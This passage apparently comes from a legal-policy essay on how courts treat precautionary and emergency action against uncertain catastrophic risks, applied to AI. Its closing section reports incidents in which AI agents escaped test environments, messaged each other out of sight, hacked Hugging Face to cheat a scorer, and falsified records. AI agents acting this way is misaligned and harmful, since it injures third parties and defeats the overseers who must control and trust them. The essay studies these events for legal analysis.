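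Stevens did not require scientific certainty either. OSHA had to show that long-term exposure more likely than not posed a significant risk, which is much easier than showing that a worker would probably die. It could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it did not have to wait for deaths.

OSHA might have won if it had calculated the risk. Testimony from one witness implied that the new limit would save two lives every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a working life of 45 years, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is close to Stevens's example of a risk that a reasonable person might act on. But OSHA had rejected the witness's estimate and relied on its policy. In 1987 it adopted the same limit again, this time with its own estimate of the risk. Workers had gone without that protection for years because OSHA had not made an estimate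 the first time.

*Benzene* is compatible with the earlier cases. In *Ethyl*, the judges let EPA rely on incomplete evidence to find a significant risk, whereas in *Benzene* OSHA had made no such finding. American officials may therefore act on an uncertain risk if they estimate how large it is and explain their reasoning, but they may not treat a lack of proof of safety as evidence of danger. An agency that restricted an AI model only because its developer could not rule out a catastrophe would be repeating OSHA's mistake, unless its statute put the burden of proof on the developer.

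*Reserve Mining* and *Ethyl* have limits as precedents for emergency action. Both courts contrasted "endanger" with stricter phrases that Congress used elsewhere, such as "imminent and substantial endangerment", so an official using a statute with the stricter wording cannot assume that a "reasonable medical concern" will be enough. Neither court approved an immediate ban. Reserve got time to build a new dump, and refiners got five years to comply.

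### After Chevron

In 1976, the D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of "endanger". The Supreme Court later made such deference a general rule in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

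The change affects what officials must prove more than how courts review their evidence. A judge no longer has to accept an agency's view that "imminent hazard" includes a hazard five years away, or that a "product" includes an AI model. But the Court noted that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires deferential review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices. So if the judge agrees that the statute covers the danger, the agency's reading of the test results should get much the same deference as before.

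Congress can also let the agency decide part of what a statute means. Goodson (2025) argues that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" are deliberately open-ended rather than ambiguous, so they give officials discretion. *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) adds that a statute may delegate this power implicitly, and predicts that judges will disagree about which readings are best. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, write that it is still unsettled how strictly judges will police such delegations.

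*Ethyl* should survive *Loper Bright*, which left earlier rulings on particular agency actions in place. Wright wrote that EPA's reading was correct, not merely reasonable, and Congress endorsed his approach in 1977 by amending the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" people. *Ethyl* would be most useful to a lawyer defending an order against an AI developer if the statute used similar words. If it did not, the lawyer could no longer ask the court to defer to the agency's reading.

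### Precaution in European law

The European Union's (EU) treaties include the precautionary principle, so its judges start by assuming that officials may act on uncertain evidence, but they still require a minimum of evidence. In 1998 EU governments banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to speed their growth. The governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern.

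In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance held that officials may impose a ban before scientists have fully demonstrated a risk, provided that the data available at the time adequately support the existence of that risk. They cannot base a ban on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified, or demand zero risk, since no company could ever prove it.

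Pfizer lost under this test. Scientists had a plausible account of how resistance could spread and some experimental evidence for it. The judges let officials depart from their committee's conclusion because the officials gave scientific reasons of comparable quality to the committee's. The Canadian Cabinet did not give reasons of comparable quality when it disagreed with its intelligence service about the convoy protests.

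Emergency measures can require stronger evidence than the precautionary principle does. In 2013 Italy banned the planting of MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised. The European Food Safety Authority found nothing new in the studies Italy relied on. Italian prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato and other farmers who planted it anyway. The relevant EU law allowed emergency measures if it was "evident" that a product was likely to pose a serious risk. In *Fidenato* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that Italy could not use the general precautionary principle to avoid that condition.

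The judges were strict because experts had already fully assessed the maize before the EU authorised it, so a government that wanted to ban it was contradicting an earlier finding of safety. A government that withdrew an AI model would often have no such finding to overcome, so the ruling counts less against emergency action on AI. *Fidenato* is a stronger precedent for the general point that officials must satisfy the wording of the emergency power they choose.

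In the same year as the Italian ban, the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, insecticides it suspected of harming bees. These had also been approved, but the Commission used its ordinary power to review approvals in light of new evidence, not an emergency power. Bayer argued that officials should have waited to act until they had updated their guidance on testing pesticides for harm to bees. In *Bayer CropScience v. Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice disagreed, reasoning that officials cannot complete an exhaustive risk assessment while the science is uncertain, which is when they need the precautionary principle.

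By then the evidence supporting the Commission had grown stronger. In 2018 the European Food Safety Authority confirmed that most outdoor uses of the three insecticides posed a risk to bees, and the EU banned all outdoor use. But that year another manufacturer, BASF, won a parallel case over a different insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of restricting it. European judges are more willing to accept weak evidence of danger than a failure to consider the consequences of a restriction.

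### Beef hormones and the duty to keep looking

World trade law has the clearest rule on what officials should do after a precautionary measure takes effect. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires governments to base their restrictions on a risk assessment. If the scientific evidence is too limited for such an assessment, Article 5.7 lets them adopt provisional measures based on the relevant information they have. They must then seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

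The EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones tested the first of these rules. The United States and Canada complained, and in 1998 the organization's Appellate Body ruled against the EU in *EC – Hormones*. It accepted that a government may follow a minority of respected scientists and that responsible governments tend to be cautious about irreversible harm. But it held that the precautionary principle could not replace a risk assessment. The EU's studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but they did not show that residues in meat did.

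One expert estimated that hormone-treated meat might give breast cancer to one woman in a million. The Appellate Body did not consider this enough, because he had not studied the residues himself. It also distinguished a real risk from the purely theoretical uncertainty that always remains, since science can never prove that a substance will never harm anyone.

The EU had not relied on Article 5.7, so it could not defend the ban as provisional. It kept the ban and accepted American duties on about $117 million of its exports a year. In 2003 it made the ban on five of the six hormones provisional. The dispute ended in a deal over beef quotas rather than a final ruling on the science.

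Trade judges take the duty to review seriously. Japan had required exporters to test each variety of fruit separately to show that fumigation killed the codling moth, a pest. In 1999 it lost a case against the United States over this rule, partly because about four years had passed without a proper review, although the missing evidence would have been fairly easy to collect.

These rules do not apply to AI models, but the duty would work well for restrictions on them. Evidence about a model can change within weeks, and the government that restricts it is often in a good position to order more tests. The Eighth Circuit similarly suggested that the trial judge ask Dr Brown about new research. Without such a duty, a precautionary order can stay in force after the uncertainty that justified it has been resolved.

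### How often precaution was a false alarm

Critics of precaution argue that governments keep restricting things that later prove harmless. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a report on hazards that governments had ignored for too long, such as asbestos, and critics complained that it left out the opposite mistake. Hansen and Tickner (2013) responded in a chapter of the agency's second report, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*.

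They searched the literature for cases that someone had called a false alarm and found 88. They then checked whether a government had really acted as a precaution, and whether later evidence had shown the action to be unnecessary. Only four cases passed both tests:

- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on food irradiation
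- measures against a fungal disease of maize in the United States

In most of the other cases, the risk had turned out to be real, scientists were still arguing about it, or no government had acted on the alarm. In some, officials had reduced one risk but increased another.

Four out of 88 does not measure how often precautionary rules are mistaken. The sample came from complaints, so it left out the many restrictions that nobody complained about and any alarms that no writer had discussed. Critics may have chosen famous cases over better examples of overreaction. The count excludes unresolved disputes, and a ban can keep a dispute unresolved for decades by ending the use that would have produced the evidence. Hansen and Tickner also did not count a case as a false alarm if the risk was real but too small to justify what governments spent on it. Their study shows that many popular examples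 of overreaction are poor ones, but it cannot show that overreaction is rare.

The swine flu campaign is the most relevant of the four to emergency powers. In early 1976 a new strain of influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated about 45 million people, but the pandemic never came. The government ended the campaign that December after the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one extra person per 100,000 vaccinated. Preparing the vaccine was a reasonable precaution. Officials could have stockpiled it and begun vaccinating only when they saw the virus spreading, although that might have been too late.

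### Sunstein's objection

The vaccine's side effects illustrate the best-known objection to the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the law professor Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version but argues that the strong version is incoherent, because precautions create risks of their own. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that delays a new drug may let patients die. If governments must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, they cannot allow, restrict or ban such an activity.

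Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They fear new technologies more than familiar ones, and dramatic accidents more than the gradual harm of going without something useful. He proposes that officials weigh the risks of both acting and not acting, and apply a separate principle to catastrophes.

The rule reducing lead in gasoline was a success, but it contributed to a new hazard. Refiners needed another way to raise octane, and many used a chemical called MTBE, which leaked from storage tanks into groundwater. McGarity's *MTBE* lists the decision to phase out lead among five points at which a different choice could have prevented or reduced the contamination. Congress had partly foreseen the problem and required EPA, before prohibiting an additive, to find that the emissions from any likely replacement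 would not be as dangerous. But the D.C. Circuit thought this requirement did not apply on its face to a rule that only reduced lead, and a test of emissions might have missed leaks from tanks anyway.

*Five Charges Against the Precautionary Principle* (Sandin and colleagues, 2002) defends the principle by arguing that officials should apply the same caution to the precaution itself. That is fair, but it does not tell them what to do when acting and not acting both look dangerous, which is Sunstein's point.

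In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that officials should first decide how much evidence of harm they will require, then apply that standard to both the activity and the proposed restriction. They should choose a restriction that the standard supports and does not also rule out. For example, if scientists can explain how a pollutant would cause serious damage, but the claim that controlling it would ruin the economy is guesswork, officials can restrict it without contradicting themselves.

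Steel's version answers the charge of incoherence, but it works only if the evidence is better on one side, which is not always the case with AI. The same ability in the models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 could plausibly have helped attackers find software flaws or helped defenders find and fix them first.

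## When the harm is extreme but its probability is tiny

In *Ethyl*, Judge Wright reasoned that a small chance of a great harm can justify action, just as a large chance of a lesser harm can. Taken to its limit, this would let officials act on almost any fear of human extinction, however far-fetched. American judges have accepted his reasoning in some fields of law and rejected it in others.

### The break-even probability

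Economists express the idea as a comparison of expected losses. Multiply the probability of a harm, p, by the size of the loss, L. A precaution that would prevent the harm is worth taking if p × L is greater than its cost, C. The probability at which the two sides are equal is therefore:

break-even probability = C / L

Suppose that an order withdrawing an AI model for a month would cost its developer and users $1 billion, and that officials fear a cyberattack on the power grid that would do $1 trillion of damage. The order breaks even if the probability of the attack is one in 1,000. If there is an even chance that the attackers would switch to another model, the order prevents only half of the expected loss, and the break-even probability doubles to one in 500.

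The arithmetic is easy, but officials rarely know p. In the simpler version of the example, with no second model, suppose that experts' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000:

| Estimate of p | Expected loss | Result of the $1 billion order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | Saves ten times what it costs |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | Costs 100 times what it saves |

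Averaging the estimates does not help much, because the most worried expert can still decide the outcome even if an official thinks that expert is probably wrong. If the official gives the highest estimate only a 10% chance of being right and the lowest a 90% chance, the weighted average is still about one in 1,000, enough to break even.

The formula also cannot override a statute that requires harm to be "likely", however large the loss.

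### From a barge to the hydrogen bomb

The break-even rule entered American law through a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with a cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless to leave it unattended. He reasoned that a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.

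Hand applied similar reasoning to political speech three years later. A jury had convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party, including Eugene Dennis, of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Under earlier cases, the government could punish such speech only if it created a "clear and present danger". Hand wrote that judges should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified restricting the speech.

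The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Hand's test and said the government did not have to wait until a revolt was about to begin. The test discounts the gravity of a harm by its improbability, but a violent revolution is so grave that the discount hardly mattered. The government won without proving how likely a revolution was, and Justice William O. Douglas complained in dissent that the record contained no evidence of the party's actual strength.

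The Court moved away from this approach in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader's speech at a rally. The justices held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech aims to incite "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Under this test, a graver crime does not lower the required probability. The Court did not overrule *Dennis*, but prosecutors could hardly have won that case under the new rule.

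*Brandenburg* protects people who urge others to break the law, but it is less clear how far it protects technical information that someone could use to cause a disaster. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had used public sources and interviews, not classified documents. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which lets judges bar people from revealing nuclear weapons data, and Judge Robert Warren blocked its publication in March.

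In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Warren accepted that the magazine's article was not a do-it-yourself guide and found only that it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, while wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", but he never estimated how probable that was.

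The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so it carries little weight as precedent.

Even so, the case closely parallels an order that stops a developer from publishing a model's weights, since nobody can undo either kind of publication. The government would have a harder time defending the order on weights, because Warren could rely on a statute written for nuclear secrets and nobody doubted that hydrogen bombs worked.

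### The collider cases

Severity is not enough by itself, as the failed lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider show. The collider is a 27-kilometre ring under the border between France and Switzerland, in which physicists smash particles together. Before it started in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) explains that the collider belongs to CERN, an international laboratory whose treaties with France and Switzerland protect it from lawsuits there. Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho therefore sued the American agencies that had helped fund the project, arguing that federal law required an environmental impact statement first. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the federal court in Hawaii dismissed the case because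 the American role was too small to bring the collider under that law. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics.

Wagner appealed and lost again in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The Ninth Circuit held that he needed to show a "credible threat of harm" and had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", according to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). The court did not accept "speculative fear" as enough. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reported that he had also sued the wrong party, since the American government did not control the collider.

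A German woman tried to make her government use its membership of CERN to stop the experiments there. In BVerfG (2010), Germany's Constitutional Court ruled her complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), she had given no "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen, and the overwhelming scientific opinion was that the experiments were safe. The judges added that general distrust of physics was not enough, and that she had to show some conceivable link between the experiments and the disaster even though she feared the destruction of the Earth.

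The German requirement is more useful for AI. A claimant can meet it without proving that a catastrophe is probable, but must explain how one would happen and answer the experts who disagree.

None of these courts held a trial on the physics. Johnson, a law professor, thinks a judge could have done so fairly. He cites *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), in which a railway in Kentucky asked a court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mine. The trial judge refused because a landslide would kill people only if a train happened to be passing. The Sixth Circuit accepted that the odds were against a disaster but reversed him, writing that a "court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

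Taken literally, that sentence would forbid most human activity. The railway also had much better evidence than the collider's critics. The trial judge had found that the mountain would probably slip to some extent, so the main doubts were about where and when.

Johnson shows why a judge could not simply use Hand's formula. Judge Richard Posner had done a cost-benefit analysis of an older collider on Long Island, which some people feared could destroy the Earth in a different way. He assumed a one-in-a-million chance of disaster over ten years and valued humanity at $500 trillion, so the expected loss was $500 million. He subtracted that and the project's $1.7 billion cost from $2.1 billion of research benefits, which left a net loss of $100 million.

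Johnson then changed two of Posner's guesses, raising the research benefits from $250 million a year to $350 million and cutting the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. These changes turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. (He seems to have left out Posner's allowance for future generations, but the gain would still be about $950 million with it included.) If each life is worth $5 million, a figure economists derive from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, the expected loss rises to $30 billion and the project looks indefensible.

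Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and methods behind a safety claim instead of trying to check the physics. They would ask whether the underlying theory is new, whether the calculations might contain mistakes, whether groupthink could have hidden a problem, and whether the scientists have something to gain. CERN's record gave him some reason for concern. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable accelerator could make black holes, but by 2001 theorists had shown that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might. Physicists then argued that any black holes would evaporate. After others questioned this, CERN adopted a new argument based on observations of dense stars called white dwarfs.

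Johnson took no position on whether a judge should have stopped the collider. His questions are worth asking about AI developers, who work with poorly understood systems and have a lot of money at stake. But scientists also change their arguments when they correct mistakes, and a judge should not penalise them for that. Almost any new technology would do badly on some of Johnson's questions, so a court that relied on them alone could stop a project without evidence that it was dangerous.

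### When the estimate may itself be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned a similar worry into a formula. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. The true probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second part is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is fairly optimistic. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

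*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of a CERN physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure that an argument is correct. A second, independent argument for safety helps, because the case for safety then fails only if both arguments do.

The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the final estimate falls to about two in a billion. Showing that a safety argument might be wrong therefore does not show that the danger is large. Allowing for error should also make people less worried by an argument for near-certain doom, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge.

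The economist Martin Weitzman found a different problem in a 2009 paper on climate change. The expected loss can grow without limit if probability falls too slowly as the possible losses get larger. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, and each time the loss grows tenfold, its probability falls only fivefold. The first case adds $100 million to the expected loss, a 2% chance of losing $10 billion adds $200 million, and a 0.4% chance of losing $100 billion adds $400 million. These amounts keep doubling, so the total has no limit. If the probability fell twentyfold each time, the total would never exceed $200 million.

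Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is a more general version of this. He measured harm as lost welfare, which rises faster than the loss in dollars as people approach ruin. He showed that the expected harm can be infinite if researchers have too little data to know how quickly the probability of outcomes falls as they become more extreme. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this result assumes society would pay almost anything to avoid a minute chance of ruin, and that people plainly do not behave this way. Capping the possible loss makes the expected harm finite, but its size then depends largely on the cap chosen.

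Sunstein's proposal for catastrophes is more practical. Officials would first count the full expected loss, including the social disruption that follows a disaster, because people tend to neglect remote risks. They would then add a margin of safety, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. In the earlier example, an official willing to pay twice the expected loss would act at one in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000. If nobody can estimate the probability, Sunstein would sometimes let officials choose the option with the least bad worst case.

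He limits this last rule to precautions that do not cost too much or create catastrophic risks of their own. Withdrawing an AI model could itself end in disaster if defenders need it to repair the power grid's software, and comparing worst cases would then not settle whether to withdraw it.

Philosophers' main objection to all such reasoning is "Pascal's mugging". In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a fabulous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability Pascal gives to the promise being kept, the stranger can offer a reward large enough that the expected value favours handing over the wallet. In the break-even formula, C / L approaches zero as L grows, so anyone who describes a big enough disaster could demand any precaution.

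To prevent this, officials would do better to require a reason for believing in the danger, as the German court did, than to ignore every probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million. The stranger gives Pascal no reason to think that paying is more likely to bring a fortune than refusing. A cut-off would lead officials to ignore each of a thousand experiments that fell just below it, even though together they would carry nearly a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster.

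*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". That is a good answer in a general debate about AI policy, but a weaker one in a dispute over a particular order. If an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%, spreading that risk evenly over 1,200 months gives about one in 12,000 a month for all AI systems together. The risk would not be spread evenly, but a judge still could not tell from the expert's figure how much of it comes from one model, or how much a one-month withdrawal would remove.

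### What private plaintiffs must show

Severity counts for least when a private person asks a federal court to stop something before it causes harm. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could injure whales. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court required more. To get a preliminary injunction, which stops conduct before trial, a plaintiff must show that:

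1. it is likely to win the case
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
3. the balance of hardships favours it
4. the order is in the public interest

The Navy won mainly because the majority thought its need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the whales. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that judges had long accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff's case was very strong, and she did not think the majority had ended that practice. Still, extinction is about as irreparable as a harm can be, but a one-in-1,000 chance of it is not "likely".

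Plaintiffs must also move quickly. In July 2026 the developer X.AI asked a federal judge to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. The judge refused a temporary order because the company had waited nearly three months after the law's signing, until three days before it took effect, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A group that has warned about AI for years would have to explain why the danger has now become urgent.

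A plaintiff seeking an injunction in federal court must first have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant is causing and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls to clients and sources abroad. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four, holding that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. The Court acknowledged in a footnote that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough, so the boundary is less clear than the main rule suggests.

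Judges have let groups sue over small risks that affect many people. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a federal rule that increased each person's risk of skin cancer by about one in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably get cancer because of the rule. The Supreme Court was stricter in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), where it refused to let an organisation rely on the statistical chance that some of its many members would suffer harm. Mank (2010) argues that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test.

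Even the more generous approach would not help much with a global catastrophe. If each person in a large population faces a one-in-200,000 risk of cancer, someone will almost certainly be hurt. A one-in-200,000 chance that everyone dies has the same expected number of deaths, but most probably nobody will be hurt, so no plaintiff can show that anyone is likely to be.

*Winter* and *Clapper* do not limit an official who issues an emergency order under a statute, but a developer who wants a federal judge to suspend the order has to satisfy both. The developer would have little trouble showing standing, since the order applies directly to it.

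### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). One of the groups, Public Citizen, alleges in its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), that the companies' systems are spreading bioweapons and cyberattacks.

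The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They challenge five practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
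- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that could escape from their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a community's health or comfort. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they cite future harm as well as past incidents in which models allegedly escaped test environments and attacked government websites. The alleged incidents give the suit a firmer basis than the collider cases had.

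The complaint also quotes the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The scientists who ran the project in the collider cases insisted that it was safe, but here people who profit from the technology have said that it is dangerous, so their warnings are hard to dismiss as the fears of outsiders.

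A company's own statements are generally admissible against it. But Amodei did not say which models would cause the harm, when it would happen, or whether a freeze on five American companies would prevent it. A 25% chance of disaster would satisfy the break-even formula many times over, but it does not show that any of the five practices is unlawful.

Suing in a state court was sensible, because *Clapper* does not apply there. California law still requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting resources to counter a threat to its mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit. That probably explains why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work. California judges also use a sliding scale for preliminary injunctions, so a plaintiff who shows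 graver interim harm can win one with a somewhat weaker legal case.

The groups still face serious obstacles. Judges are reluctant to stop a nuisance before it has happened, and the past incidents may support an order against hacking but not a ban on all new models. California courts can also decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require setting complex economic policy, which they tend to leave to legislators and regulators. Gillmor suggested much the same about the collider. The companies can add that foreign developers would continue without them. They also could not safely agree among themselves to slow down, since a separate lawsuit already accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to do that, according to Bot Mutiny.

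As of 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, made a narrower request in September, when it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. A federal judge had sent the case back to state court that month (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida's motion was still pending in November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, but it did not say the lawsuit was the reason.

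Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. According to Claims Journal, they want a judge to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge would probably find Florida's request easier to grant, because a company can hire an outside overseer. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is aligned, so the eight states' condition could amount to a ban on self-improving models.

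## What evidence of catastrophic AI risk would hold up

*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper by staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee for a hearing in May 2025, described the risks of the most capable AI models as "for the moment, speculative and remote", though it mentioned research on deceptive models and on AI help with biological weapons. Since then, developers have admitted that their models broke into other companies' computers, and governments have tested models that can carry out long cyberattacks by themselves.

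A sceptical judge would probably give the most weight to incidents, followed by evaluations, companies' admissions and forecasts. But the most reliable evidence concerns the smaller harms. The best-documented incident of 2026 injured nobody. The forecasts deal directly with mass death, but they depend mostly on personal judgement.

### Incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It gave a much fuller account five weeks later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

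The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent, a copy of a model working on a task by itself, left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart and offline, but they began exchanging messages, and by 26 May one had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

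In early July the agents' activity crashed the package store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing without realising how much the agents had been cooperating. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started a new message board.

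Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit groups that study dangerous AI behaviour, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents used login details exposed online and previously unreported software flaws to gain administrator-level control of parts of the company's systems by 12 July, and they took a limited amount of private data.

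The agents then took over a research cluster in OpenAI's own network on 19 July. An alert that day finally led staff to start shutting down the test runs. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

The agents did all this to cheat on a test. They had already worked out the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they reached them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. The attack did not improve their scores.

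The incident shows that AI agents can escape a test environment, organise themselves and break into another company without anyone telling them to. The evidence is unusually good because OpenAI's account damages its own reputation, Hugging Face discovered the intrusion independently, and OpenAI gave the outside researchers about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised but then joined it, while others declined to take part.

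A developer's lawyer would reply that OpenAI created the conditions for the attack. It gave the models hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and left off safeguards it uses for customers. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if anyone had switched it on for these tests. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model OpenAI never planned to release.

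These are good arguments against withdrawing a model from the public, but they are much weaker against an order that restricts how developers train and test models, because developers have to turn safeguards off to find out what a model can do. The remaining 5% or so of the agents were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

The independent investigation had limits a judge would want to know about. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and OpenAI and the researchers agreed to leave out how well the company's safeguards had worked. The researchers spent only six days on site. They could check only small parts of the long records by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. They acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, although Greenblatt (2026)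 reported that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

An official who acted on OpenAI's first statement would have got important facts wrong. OpenAI initially called the main model "pre-release" but explained a week later that it had never intended to release the model, so an order blocking its release would have achieved nothing.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-outs by their own models about a week apart, and both paused some evaluations, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says Meta has reported similar behaviour. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to slip malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions.

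The number of organisations involved makes it hard to blame one company's carelessness. But all these incidents happened during testing, so they are weaker evidence of how the models behave with ordinary customers.

### Evaluations

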